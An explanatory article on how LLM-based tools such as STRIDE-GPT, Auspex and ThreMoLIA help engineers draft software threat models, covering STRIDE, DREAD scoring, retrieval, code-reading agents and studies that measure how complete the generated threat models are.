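# Using language models to help engineers build threat models

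## What a threat model is and what OpenAI asked for in 2023

A threat model describes a system, the ways someone could attack it, and the planned responses. Engineers prefer to write one while the system is still being designed, because flaws are easier to fix then. The work is slow and depends on specialists, so several tools now use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and writes answers to instructions, to do part of it. For example, STRIDE-GPT is an open-source program that drafts a threat model from a description of a system. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, asked for this kind of help in June 2023, when it opened a grant program for defensive uses of AI in computer security.

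Threat modelers commonly organize their work around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good enough job? Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, recommends them as a common language across a business. Fifteen practitioners used nearly the same wording to open *What is threat modeling?* in the Threat Modeling Manifesto. Teams usually answer the first question with a drawing of the system. They answer the second by listing threats, which researchers call threat elicitation. For each threat, the team then either chooses a mitigation, meaning a change or control that prevents the threat or limits its harm, or accepts the risk.

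Judging whether the team did a good enough job is much harder. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and two other Microsoft security staff conceded that there was no well-established way to measure a threat model's quality. They also explained why even a thorough model cannot prove that a system is secure. Two components that each resist an attack alone may fail when combined, because combining them often breaks an assumption behind one of them. For instance, a program designed for an office network faces new attackers once someone connects it to the internet.

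### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Engineers usually draw the system as a data flow diagram, which shows four kinds of element: outside users (people, but also other companies' servers), processes (running programs), data stores (files and databases) and data flows (one-way arrows for data on the move). Shostack (2008) recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* that Microsoft's engineers added a dotted line for the trust boundary, which separates parts of the system that the designers trust to different degrees. The edge between the public internet and a private network is one such boundary, and the edge between two virtual machines can be another. Drawing these boundaries is useful because a call that crosses one often needs a check on who is calling and what they may do, and the receiving side may have to treat the data as untrusted, according to Tufts University's *Overview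 of Threat Modeling*.

Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, and they warn that a poor diagram leads to a poor threat model. In their example, a system that collects sales figures, the initial diagram showed a database but nobody reading from it. The reader matters for security because anyone who can read the database can leak it, even though a designer might consider the reader out of scope.

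After finishing the drawing, the team looks for threats. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) reports that Microsoft used to ask its developers to brainstorm at this point and found that they did better with some structure. STRIDE provides that structure by sorting threats into six categories, each defined by the property of a secure system that its threats violate. The examples below adapt Shostack's.

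| Category | Property that fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | An attacker's web site passes for microsoft.com |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters data as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A user denies sending an email that he did send |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A company's customer list appears on a public site |
| Denial of service | Availability | An attacker crashes a web site |
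| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A user with a limited account gains an administrator's powers |

In early threat modeling meetings at Microsoft, engineers went through the diagram piece by piece and tried all six categories on each piece. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling* explains that they then noticed some combinations make no sense. A data store only holds data and runs with no privileges, so there are none to elevate. A human customer can deny having placed an order, and an impostor can pose as her, but "tampering with the customer" means nothing useful to a software designer. Removing these combinations leaves a short table, and the method that uses it is called STRIDE-per-element.

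| Element | Categories that apply | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | S, R | 2 |
| Process | S, T, R, I, D, E | 6 |
| Data store | T, I, D (also R if it holds logs) | 3 (or 4) |
| Data flow | T, I, D | 3 |

Logs get special treatment because they are the usual defense against repudiation. An attacker who wants to deny an action later may flood the log with junk entries.

### A worked example

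The table can be applied to a small example from *Improving the threat model*, part of OpenAI's documentation for Codex Security, a product that scans code for security problems. The example describes an application programming interface (API), the part of a service that receives requests from other programs. This API handles account changes. It accepts structured requests and file uploads, checks identities with an internal authentication service and writes billing changes through another internal service.

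What follows is an illustration, and the diagram is not OpenAI's. It has one outside user, three processes (the public API, the authentication service and the billing service) and one data store, a billing database that OpenAI's description leaves implicit. Four one-way flows connect them: the user's request to the API, the API's identity check, the API's instruction to the billing service, and the billing service's write to the database. The per-element table then gives

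(1 × 2) + (3 × 6) + (1 × 3) + (4 × 3) = 2 + 18 + 3 + 12 = 35 candidate threats.

Two competent engineers could easily reach different totals for the same software, because the total depends heavily on how they draw the diagram. An engineer who also draws the four replies as arrows adds 12 candidates and reaches 47. The diagram also repeats the mistake in the sales system, since nothing reads the billing database. Adding an accounting program that reads it, and the arrow connecting them, would add nine candidates to the original 35.

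A candidate is also too vague to act on. For example, "The API can be spoofed" is true of almost any API, and it doesn't specify who would pose as the API, to whom, or for what gain. An attacker might build a copy of the service to collect customers' passwords, in which case the customer's software has to verify the server's certificate. Or an attacker already inside the company's network might send instructions to the billing service as though they came from the API, and the billing service might obey anything that arrives from inside. In that case, the billing service has to require proof of identity from its callers. If it already does, the engineer can write down why no change is needed and move on. The diagram doesn't show who the attacker is, how the attack would work, or which defenses are already in place.

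In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a diagram of only a few elements produces at least 18 candidate threats, many or most of which are not meaningful. For example, if any program may call an API, it doesn't matter whether a caller lies about its identity. In the account-change system, however, a caller with a false identity could alter someone else's bill, so the same category of threat against the same kind of element may be the most serious on the list. Microsoft considers this analysis of each threat to be the real work and the source of the value.

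### What rule-based tools automate

Software has long automated the listing of threats. In the free Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, an engineer draws the diagram and the tool applies stored rules to it. Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* gives the rule for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants hostile code in a web page for other visitors' browsers to run. The tool lists this threat whenever data flows to a web server or web application, unless the engineer has marked the target as cleaning both its input and its output. Other rules depend on whether a flow crosses a particular trust boundary or whether its web traffic is encrypted.

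Microsoft changed how much of this to automate more than once. According to *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen), an early prototype generated a very long list that the user had to prune, and its replacement produced only the pairings of elements with categories. The 2014 version generates threats from interactions between elements instead of from single elements (Rains, *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available*), so its output for the account-change system would not match the 35 above. OWASP Threat Dragon, an open-source alternative, also picks ready-made STRIDE threats by element type and boundary crossing. *ThreatForest* (2026) notes that such tools do not take source code as input.

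These tools apply their rules consistently, however many arrows a diagram has. Microsoft designed its own with people outside security in mind. But the rules draw on what *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) calls static threat libraries. A rule can use only the properties that its author thought to include and the engineer remembered to fill in. If a design document explains that the billing service accepts every internal request, a rule can't use that fact unless someone has added a checkbox for it.

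The output can also be long. In *strideSEA* (2025), the Microsoft tool produced a report of 102 unmitigated threats from one system's data flow diagram. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *How to get started analyzing an application threat model* tells developers to review each threat in such a report, write an analysis of how the application guards against it and set its status by hand.

Scandariato and colleagues measured how long it takes to find threats without a tool. They had 57 master's students in computer science apply STRIDE to a newspaper publishing system, in teams of three to five. The 41 students in the main study worked from diagrams of 7 to 26 elements (the account-change diagram has nine). For each pairing of element and category, the students consulted a tree of more concrete threats, which had as many as 16 end points for information disclosure and 20 for denial of service.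 The teams found 1.8 correct threats per hour, or half as many when the time for writing them up was included. An exhaustive analysis would have covered 214 threats on average. At the students' pace, one analyst would need up to 7 working days for the smallest diagram and up to 26 for the largest.

Those last figures are an extrapolation. The teams grouped similar elements together and never attempted the full list, and an experienced analyst might well be faster than a student. Still, practitioners also describe the process as slow. Crossman, Plummer and colleagues (2025), who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, write in *Auspex* that a manual threat model takes weeks to months even with existing tools, though they were arguing for their own tool. Some of that time is probably spent waiting for people and documents. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout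 and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security staff at seven large organizations. A typical exercise there involved the developers, a product owner, an architect and a facilitator from the security team. The organizations had trouble obtaining architecture documents and extending the practice to more teams.

Expertise matters most for threats that nothing in the problem statement suggests. Hernan and colleagues went through their sales system flow by flow but missed a simple attack until a question in a published checklist led them to it. A salesperson could submit the same valid figures twice and win a prize for the inflated total. The attack was well known, but they thought even experienced security people could easily overlook it. Engineers needed to know about replayed messages to find the attack, and how the company used its reports to judge it. An LLM has been trained on a great deal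 of text about attacks and can read a written description of a system, so it could plausibly help engineers connect the two.

### OpenAI's request

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023) are dated June 1, 2023. OpenAI's call for proposals listed 16 general project ideas, including automatic patching, decoy systems to trap attackers and help with moving code to safer programming languages. The threat modeling entry reads, in full, "Aid security engineers and developers to create robust threat models." OpenAI did not define "robust", name a method such as STRIDE or propose a test, although one of the program's stated aims was to find ways to measure what AI models can do in security.

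OpenAI set aside $1 million for grants in increments of $10,000, given as direct funding, credits for using its models or an equivalent, so it could fund at most 100 projects. It wanted applicants to license or distribute their results for the widest public benefit. It strongly preferred practical applications, meaning tools, methods and processes for defense, and excluded offensive-security projects. A tool that helps an ordinary development team draft a threat model fits that description well.

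It is unclear whether OpenAI ever funded a threat-modeling project. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024) reported more than 600 applications and described eight funded projects, none of which concerns threat modeling. The closest are from a company that looks for mistakes in software configuration and a Boston University group working on how well LLMs detect and fix vulnerabilities in code. Both examine existing software rather than a design. OpenAI presented the eight as only a few of the projects it had supported, so it may have funded a threat-modeling project without publicizing it.

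The program has since grown and shifted its emphasis. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 5, 2026), OpenAI committed $10 million in credits through the program and sought teams with a proven record of finding and fixing vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named four initial recipients. Socket and Semgrep work on the security of the outside components that go into software, while Calif and Trail of Bits combine OpenAI's models with experts in vulnerability research. Neither announcement mentions threat modeling.

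## How the tools turn a system description into a list of threats

The software index Ecosyste.ms dates STRIDE-GPT's code repository to April 10, 2023, about seven weeks before OpenAI published its list. The tool's author, Matthew Adams, was head of security enablement at the bank Citi when he discussed it in SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024). He had sat through many half-day workshops that began with a blank sheet of paper and a struggle to explain what security staff meant by a threat. After ChatGPT came out, he wanted to let developers get a first threat model just by describing their application. Later designs add steps around that single request to the model, and each added step can fail in its own way.

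### One prompt

In STRIDE-GPT's web version, the user describes the application and enters its type, how users sign in, whether it faces the internet and how sensitive its data is. The program inserts the answers into a fixed prompt and sends it to an LLM the user has chosen. A user who has only an architecture diagram can upload it, and a separate model call first turns it into a written description. The "quick" command does much the same from a text file.

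*Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling* (Batista, 2025) reproduces the prompt that the tool used at the time. The prompt tells the model to act as a security expert with more than 20 years' experience of STRIDE. It requests three or four credible threats per category, where applicable, and stresses that they must reflect the details supplied. The model returns a category, a scenario and a potential impact for each threat, along with suggestions for improving the system description.

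A full answer therefore holds 18 to 24 threats, however many elements the system has. STRIDE-per-element gave 35 candidates for the account-change API and would give hundreds for a large system. The LLM in effect prunes the candidates as it writes, without recording which ones it left out.

For the account-change API, the user might enter "web application", "confidential", "internet-facing" and a two-sentence description. The rows below are an invented example of the kind of answer the tool could return.

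| Category | Scenario | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An attacker submits an account change with a customer's stolen login token | The attacker takes over the account |
| Tampering | A customer edits the account number in a request, and the API forwards it unchecked | Another customer's bill changes |
| Denial of service | An attacker uploads huge files until the API runs out of storage | Customers cannot change their accounts |

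A suggested improvement, also made up as an example, would be to state how the billing service checks which program is calling it. OpenAI's two-sentence description omits this, so the model can only raise the possibility that the service trusts every internal request.

Small details in a system description can make a threat specific. Batista tested on Sundial, a platform for sustainability data at a Portuguese engineering institute. Her description mentioned that a login token stays valid for 15 days unless the user logs out. With that detail, a model can generate a threat in which a thief uses a stolen token for two weeks, instead of a generic threat of token theft that applies to most web applications. Batista found generic threats common enough that she wrote a second prompt. In it, she told the model to replace any threat that could apply to any system, and she gave one bad example for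 each STRIDE category.

Company jargon causes a different kind of error. Adams gives the example of a description that mentions a "vault". The model might take this to mean either of two commercial products that store passwords and keys but work somewhat differently, or even a physical vault. He recommends naming the product and explaining what it does in the system.

### Mitigations, tests and DREAD scores

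STRIDE-GPT can also generate mitigations, attack trees, test cases and risk scores. The following examples, also invented, use the tampering threat in the table. One mitigation would be for the API to check that the account belongs to the person making the request. An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal, here changing someone else's bill, and branches into ways of reaching it: altering the account number, stealing a token, or calling the billing service from inside the network.

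The test cases use Gherkin, a structured way of writing tests in ordinary words. One might read, "Given a customer signed in to account A, when she requests a change to account B, then the API rejects the request and account B's bill stays the same." Someone still has to write the code that runs each test.

Mitigations depend on facts about the organization as well as the system. Priyanka Raghavan, who interviewed Adams for SE Radio, had tried the tool on a hobby project with a single sign-on system. The tool recommended a second authentication step, which she thought excessive for that application. Adams agreed that a model can't account for how much risk an organization will accept unless the user supplies that information.

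The tool scores risks with DREAD. The method began with Jason Taylor of Microsoft's Internet Explorer team and appeared in a 2003 book, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026). Aalto University's *Software Security and Large Language Models* presents DREAD's five categories as questions: how much damage the threat could cause, how easily an attacker could reproduce it, how easily an attacker could exploit it, how many users it would affect and how easily someone could discover it.

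Starlog's *STRIDE GPT*, an article about the tool, gives the score as the average of five ratings from 1 to 10. STRIDE-GPT's own documentation confirms that the tool produces DREAD scores but doesn't give a formula. The code in *Risk Assessment*, which documents a different tool, uses the same average:

score = (damage + reproducibility + exploitability + affected users + discoverability) / 5

If the model rated the tampering threat 7, 9, 8, 4 and 6, the score would be 34 / 5 = 6.8. But an attacker who can change one customer's bill can probably change them all, so a reviewer might raise "affected users" from 4 to 9, bringing the score to 7.8. Averaging can also hide severe damage, since a threat with the maximum damage rating of 10 and fours for everything else scores only 5.2. The scores are useful for starting a discussion about priorities, but I would not decide what to fix by ranking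 them.

### A chain of prompts

Auspex, the tool that Crossman and colleagues built at JPMorgan Chase, spreads the work over several prompts. It can start from text, but its main example starts from an architecture diagram:

1. From the diagram, a model writes an architecture description that covers components, entry points, data flows, security boundaries and outside dependencies.
2. From that description, it writes the application details, a shorter and more specific version.
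3. From both texts, it lists the key features, which deserve the most attention in the analysis.
4. From all three, it lists the in-scope components, which the threat model has to include.

Auspex combines the results into what Crossman and colleagues call a solution description. The user then picks a role for the model, such as experienced threat modeler or cloud security analyst, and the prompt for that role produces a list of threat scenarios. Two more prompts label each scenario. One assigns STRIDE categories, and the other records whether the threat affects confidentiality, integrity or availability (the CIA triad).

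The result is a table called a threat matrix. If TS is the list of threat scenarios t₁ to tₙ, then the matrix is

TM = [TS, CIA(TS), STRIDE(TS)]

and row i contains the scenario tᵢ, its CIA label and its STRIDE label. The altered account number would give a row reading "customer edits the account number; integrity; tampering". Auspex can add further columns for mitigations or known attack techniques.

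STRIDE plays a smaller part in Auspex than in STRIDE-GPT. STRIDE-GPT prompts the model for threats under each STRIDE category, so an answer with nothing under repudiation looks incomplete. Auspex applies the categories after it has written the scenarios, so they cannot add a missing threat or remove a false one. The completeness of its output depends more on the earlier steps. If the list of in-scope components omits the billing database, for example, the later prompts may never produce a threat against it.

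The chain of prompts lets people catch such mistakes, because they can view and edit each intermediate text. An engineer who sees an arrow described backwards can correct the description before the tool derives threats from it. With a single prompt, she would have to infer the mistake from the finished list of threats.

Crossman and colleagues attribute much of Auspex's value to "tradecraft prompting", which means writing the working knowledge of the bank's own threat modelers into the prompts. They contrast this with STRIDE-GPT's prompts, which only briefly describe a role and a task. They published simplified prompts but withheld the full ones as proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how much the extra knowledge contributes. In their trial on eight bank systems, Auspex used GPT-4-Turbo, now several generations old, and produced 28 to 35 scenarios per system.

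Careful prompting cannot recover what the diagram leaves out. In *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026) studied this problem in systems that control physical equipment, whose documentation is often incomplete or out of date. One of their cases was the FrostyGoop malware, which cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Public reports described the heating system's general layout but left out its firewall rules and the exact location of its remote access points. Huang and colleagues built a tool that uses LLMs to reconstruct an architecture from such fragments, and they acknowledge that the result depends on the quality and completeness of the input. A reconstruction can help an engineer notice a gap, but someone who knows the system has to confirm whatever the model filled in.

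STRIDE-GPT has since added a diagram editor (in version 0.18), which avoids some misreadings because the program reads components, connections and trust boundaries directly from the saved file instead of having a model interpret a picture. The program can also draft a data flow diagram from a written description. The user corrects the diagram, and later prompts present it as the authoritative account of the system.

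### Retrieval and checking

The two designs above rely mainly on the model's training and the contents of the prompt. ThreMoLIA, a tool from the Blekinge Institute of Technology in Sweden, adds a searchable store of documents. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025) proposed the tool in *ThreMoLIA*, and Adamov and colleagues, who work with the telecom company Ericsson, later tested a version that runs on GPT-5. The tool was designed for applications with built-in LLMs, but it also handles conventional software.

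The store holds threat catalogs, design documents and earlier threat models of the same system or similar ones. The program converts each document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the user's request the same way, finds the documents with the closest vectors and adds them to the prompt. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation. For the account-change API, the program might find an old threat model of another service that calls the same billing system. That threat model might note that the billing system trusts every internal caller, a fact that would not be in a general-purpose model's training data.

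Jedrzejewski and colleagues expected that matching a request with the right documents would be harder because teams use their own terms and draw diagrams in different styles. They also expected that important details would get lost if the program retrieves too much, and that text beyond the model's limit may be cut off. They cite evidence that LLMs prefer text written by other LLMs. This could become a problem as the store fills with machine-drafted threat models, because an error in one draft might be used as source material for the next.

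The other addition is a check on the output. The 2025 plan called for a program to test whether the threat model has the right format and then whether it stays consistent when the input changes. For instance, adding a new component to a diagram shouldn't remove the threats to an unrelated one (my example). The tool would summarize the results in a health score, and users could revise their request if the score was low.

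In the version of ThreMoLIA tested in 2026, an LLM reviews the generated threats and removes those it judges to be hallucinations, or threats with no basis in the system. Adamov and colleagues left the details of this review for a later paper. In their test, ThreMoLIA covered more known vulnerabilities than Microsoft's rule-based tool, but they did not count false positives, so it is unclear how many invented threats remain after the review or how many valid ones it deletes. The deletion of valid threats worries me more, because an engineer can cross out an invented threat but never sees one that the program has removed.

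### Reading the code

Source code can settle questions that a description leaves open. STRIDE-GPT began reading project files in version 0.10, which summarized a project's introductory file and some key files. Version 0.16 added a command called "analyze", in which the model works as an agent, meaning that it chooses which files to open next. According to STRIDE-GPT's documentation, a run has three stages. First, a model surveys the code and proposes a plan for dividing it into subsystems, and the user can approve the plan. Next, a model explores each subsystem by listing folders, searching for text and reading files, and it reports threats as it finds them. A final step merges the findings and adds threats that span subsystems.

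The user can assign two models to this work. A stronger "architect" handles the planning and final merging, which take relatively few calls but shape the whole result, and a cheaper "worker" does most of the reading. The split makes economic sense, but the tool still relies on the worker to identify dangerous code, and the worker can miss a flaw even when the plan directs it to the right file.

The documentation includes a sample report on a fictional payments service. One threat in the report resembles the tampering example above. The service takes the payment amount from the customer's request and never compares it with the order, so a customer can pay less than the full price. The report gives the file and the exact lines. For the account-change API, the same kind of search could show whether the billing service checks its callers, which the written description could not show.

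Since version 0.20, released in September 2026, the worker has had to quote the code behind each threat, and the program searches the file for the quotation. If the quotation isn't there, the program marks the evidence as unverified but keeps the threat in the report. This catches invented code but doesn't establish that real code is vulnerable, since a check that seems to be missing may be in another file or in a gateway outside the repository.

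STRIDE-GPT takes a similar approach to labels. The nonprofit MITRE publishes ATT&CK, a catalog of attackers' techniques with an ID for each one, such as T1499 for a type of denial of service. It also publishes ATLAS, a counterpart for attacks on AI systems. Because LLMs sometimes invent plausible IDs, version 0.17 of STRIDE-GPT added reference lists generated from MITRE's data and an instruction to use only the IDs and names on them. According to the documentation, this eliminates invented IDs, though an instruction alone can't guarantee that. A real ID can also be a poor fit for the threat. In the sample report, a threat about card numbers in a log has the ID for "Credentials In Files", although a card number is neither a password nor a key.

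The mistakes fixed in version 0.20 show how an agent can miss a large part of a system. The planner used to receive an alphabetical sample of file names, so one folder near the start of the alphabet could fill the whole sample. On crAPI, a practice application from the security nonprofit OWASP, the plan left out two of six services, but the program still reported the run as complete. A subsystem whose analysis had crashed also looked the same as one with no threats. The program now samples from every folder and records why work on each subsystem stopped.

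A more basic limit is that code shows what a program does but often not what the business wants it to do. Suppose the account-change API lets support staff edit any customer's bill. That could be a serious flaw or the main purpose of their job, and the code may look the same in both cases. Code is also unavailable during the design stage, when flaws are easiest to fix.

Agentic runs also cost more. The sample report for a small fictional service took 34 model calls and 58 tool uses to list five threats, while the quick command needs only a single pass. According to STRIDE-GPT's documentation, a full run on a large repository with a leading model can be expensive, though it gives no prices. The documentation recommends setting a spending limit with the model provider. Users can also cap the number of calls, but the program then skips any subsystem it hasn't reached when it hits the cap.

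### What the model provider receives

STRIDE-GPT does not store application details, but it sends them to the company that runs the chosen model, along with any diagrams and the generated threats. That company may log them under its own policies. Adams considers threat models to be among an organization's more sensitive information, although he also thinks a system should be able to withstand an attacker who has read its threat model.

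The analyze command exposes more, because the model has to read source code. Using two models can also share the system's details with two companies, as in the sample run, where the architect model came from OpenAI and the worker model from Anthropic. Before version 0.20, the agent could also open the hidden folders where version-control software keeps its records. Automated build systems sometimes leave access tokens there, so a model could have read a working credential along with the code.

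A team can avoid outside providers by running a model on its own machines, which STRIDE-GPT supports, or it can choose a provider with stricter privacy terms. It can also remove sensitive details before sharing a system description. Batista reviewed everything about the institute's application before she gave it to a model. Deciding what to remove takes some judgment, because the details a company would most like to hide are often the ones the model needs. Adams, for example, cleared up the confusion over the vault by naming the product.

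## How complete the generated threat models are

An engineer saves little time with a drafted threat model that leaves out the threats that matter, so researchers have tried to measure how much the drafts include. Most of them compute some version of coverage, also called recall:

coverage = known items that the draft includes / all known items

Coverage can be measured against threats that people have listed or vulnerabilities that testers know are in the system. Suppose a company's security staff know of 10 threats to the account-change API, and a tool's draft includes 8 of them, so its coverage is 8 / 10 = 80%. If a later review finds five more threats and the draft includes one of them, coverage falls to 9 / 15 = 60%, although the draft has not changed.

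Nobody can prove that a list of threats is complete, because nobody knows how many threats remain unidentified. Adamov and colleagues argue that the number of valid threats to a system has no theoretical upper limit. A coverage score divides by the number of known threats, so it only compares a draft with a particular answer key. The score depends heavily on who wrote the key and what counts as a match.

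Coverage also doesn't measure how many of the listed threats are irrelevant. A draft with the same 8 threats and 200 irrelevant ones would still score 80%. Its precision, the share of listed threats that are valid, would be low. But precision is hard to compute here, because someone has to decide whether each extra threat is irrelevant or is valid but missing from the key.

### Lists written by people

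The obvious way to check how complete a generated threat model is is to compare it with a reference threat model, a list of threats that people have made for the same system. In *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025) built four reference models to represent the work of novice and expert threat modelers. They used two applications with biometric authentication, which recognizes users by a physical trait such as a face. Six LLM-based tools then produced 56 threat models of the two applications.

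The generated threats somewhat resembled those people identified, but the tools performed poorly by comparison. They did worst on expert-level threats, which are the ones a team without a security specialist needs the most help with. The choice of LLM affected the results about as much as the prompting approach did, such as whether the prompt included examples, background knowledge or a role for the model to play.

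Matching 56 threat models against four baselines by hand would take a long time, so the researchers automated it with a sentence transformer, a model that compares sentences by their vectors, much as ThreMoLIA matches a request with documents. The method is repeatable, but it can miss a match when the same threat is worded differently, or make a false match when different threats are worded alike. In an invented example of the first error, "a customer edits the account number in a request" and "the API never checks who owns the record" could describe the same flaw. In an invented example of the second, "an attacker steals a login token" and "an attacker steals a signing key" need different mitigations. Missed matches lower a tool's score and false matches raise it, so it is unclear whether the low scores are too low or too high.

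Threat lists written by people also have gaps. Hernan and colleagues overlooked the double-submission attack on their sales system until they used a checklist. If a tool had been graded against their first list, it would have received no credit for finding that attack, and a strict scorer might have counted the finding as a false positive.

Even a correct match may not help anyone. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, by Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the benchmark, examines what the tools wrote about a face-recognition login. STRIDE-GPT listed logging every successful and failed sign-in as a threat, although it is a mitigation. ChatGPT warned that attackers might keep trying different feature vectors, the numbers that the software computes from a face, and recommended limiting attempts and locking accounts. The researchers cite both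 as mindless repetition of common security knowledge. They want a description to pinpoint the design flaw, argue why it matters and fit the system. Coverage scores reflect these qualities only if the person or program doing the matching requires them.

### Labels from security frameworks

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on 100 designs for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. A security engineer drafted each design with help from an LLM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a software engineer reviewed it. Two security engineers then wrote the threat model together. The team also deployed each design to a test environment to confirm that it worked. Building the dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert effort.

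The models received the code that sets up each system and, in half of the settings, the code that draws its architecture diagram. The table gives their scores when they had both kinds of code and three worked examples. OWASP's Top 10 lists ten broad risks to web applications, and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a detailed catalog of software weaknesses.

| Model | Model date | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | MITRE ATT&CK | CWE |
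|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 49.9% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 (first release) | 95.7% | 74.8% | 41.0% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 (preview) | 92.9% | 85.1% | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 88.8% | 71.8% | 42.3% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 84.2% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 25.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | 19.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |

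The STRIDE, OWASP and ATT&CK scores probably measure whether the right labels appear in a model's answer, so they don't show that GPT-4.1 found nearly every threat. Munshi and colleagues don't spell out the matching rule. They describe the scores as the share of reference threats that a model captured, but they compute a separate score for each framework. If the scores counted individual threats, a threat that GPT-4.1 found would count under every framework, and the same runs could hardly score 98.7% on one and 49.9% on another. The scores also fall as the number of labels grows, from 6 in STRIDE and 10 in OWASP's list to hundreds in ATT&CK and CWE.

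If a test compares only STRIDE labels, a list could get full marks and miss every threat in the experts' key. Suppose the key for the account-change API has 12 threats, two in each STRIDE category, and a tool lists six threats, one per category, none of which is in the key. All six labels appear on both lists, so label coverage is 6 / 6 = 100%, while threat coverage is 0 / 12 = 0%. STRIDE-GPT would do very well on such a test almost regardless of what it wrote, because its prompt requests threats in every category.

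The ATT&CK score is harder to earn by accident, but it doesn't estimate threat coverage either. A model may find the right threat but give it the ID of a neighboring technique, which earns no credit. It may also give the right ID to an attack on the wrong component. So the share of threats that GPT-4.1 found could be well above or well below 49.9%.

The test is more useful for comparing prompts, because the answer key stays the same. With the diagram code included, the three worked examples raised GPT-4o's STRIDE score from 66.3% to 84.2%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 98.4% to 92.9% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 57.6% to 19.6%. A team that improves its prompt for one model should probably test it again after switching to another.

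### Labeling threats to 5G networks

Two studies of 5G mobile networks tested only how well models label threats. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025), in *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, gave models the names of six known threats and asked which STRIDE categories applied to each. The models were GPT-4o and Grok-2, both from 2024, and Sonar, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from early 2025. This task is much narrower than threat elicitation because the models did not have to find any threats.

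Average accuracy was 63% when the models had neither examples nor internet search, and 71% when they had both. The test has 36 yes-or-no decisions (six threats, each checked against six categories), and the right answer to 22 of them is no, so a program that always answered no would score 61%. Some of the improvement may come from copying, since one of the examples closely resembled a test item and had the same labels. With examples and no internet search, every model got every label right for that item.

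The models tended to miss threats that follow from other threats. For instance, they labeled eavesdropping on a network connection as information disclosure but almost never as spoofing or tampering, though an attacker could go on to do either because the connection is unprotected. Other errors are debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that handles users' access. All the models labeled this as spoofing, but the answer key lists only information disclosure because it is written from the point of view of the user whose data leaks. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their labels may not be the only valid ones, and I would not count spoofing as an error here.

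A follow-up, *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026), gave the same six threats, now with descriptions, to eight small open models with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Four were general-purpose Llama models that Meta released in 2024, three were versions of Llama adapted to telecom, and one was a version adapted to security.

The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall, and reduced the score for unusable answers. The general-purpose Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored highest with one answer per threat, at 68.75%. The adapted models did not consistently beat the general ones. In one setting, the smallest Llama model reached 100% recall by selecting 29 of the 30 labels available in its usable answers, 16 of them wrongly.

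### Known vulnerabilities

Adamov and colleagues compared generated threats with known vulnerabilities instead of human threat lists, using two applications deliberately made vulnerable for security practice. The test included 7 known vulnerabilities in AzureGoat, a cloud application, and 63 in VulnBank, a banking application. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions to ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5 (August 2025), and to the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool. An expert counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

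| Application | Tool and input | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, diagram only | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, both documentation runs merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |
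| VulnBank | Microsoft tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |

In the headline comparison, which uses ThreMoLIA's best result on each application, ThreMoLIA found 65 of 70 vulnerabilities (92.9%) and the Microsoft tool found 39 (55.7%). ThreMoLIA's total includes the merged runs, which had extra documentation. Using the diagram-only result for VulnBank would lower the total to 53 (75.7%). That comparison is fairer, although ThreMoLIA's result in each configuration still combines three runs, while the Microsoft tool's comes from one.

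The merged result also shows that the output varies between runs. The run with less documentation covered 54 vulnerabilities and the run with more covered 52, with 48 in common. Together they covered 58, so an engineer who stopped after either run would have missed at least four that the same tool could find. In *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026) likewise found that, for privacy threats, having several LLM agents work together can make the results more accurate and comprehensive.

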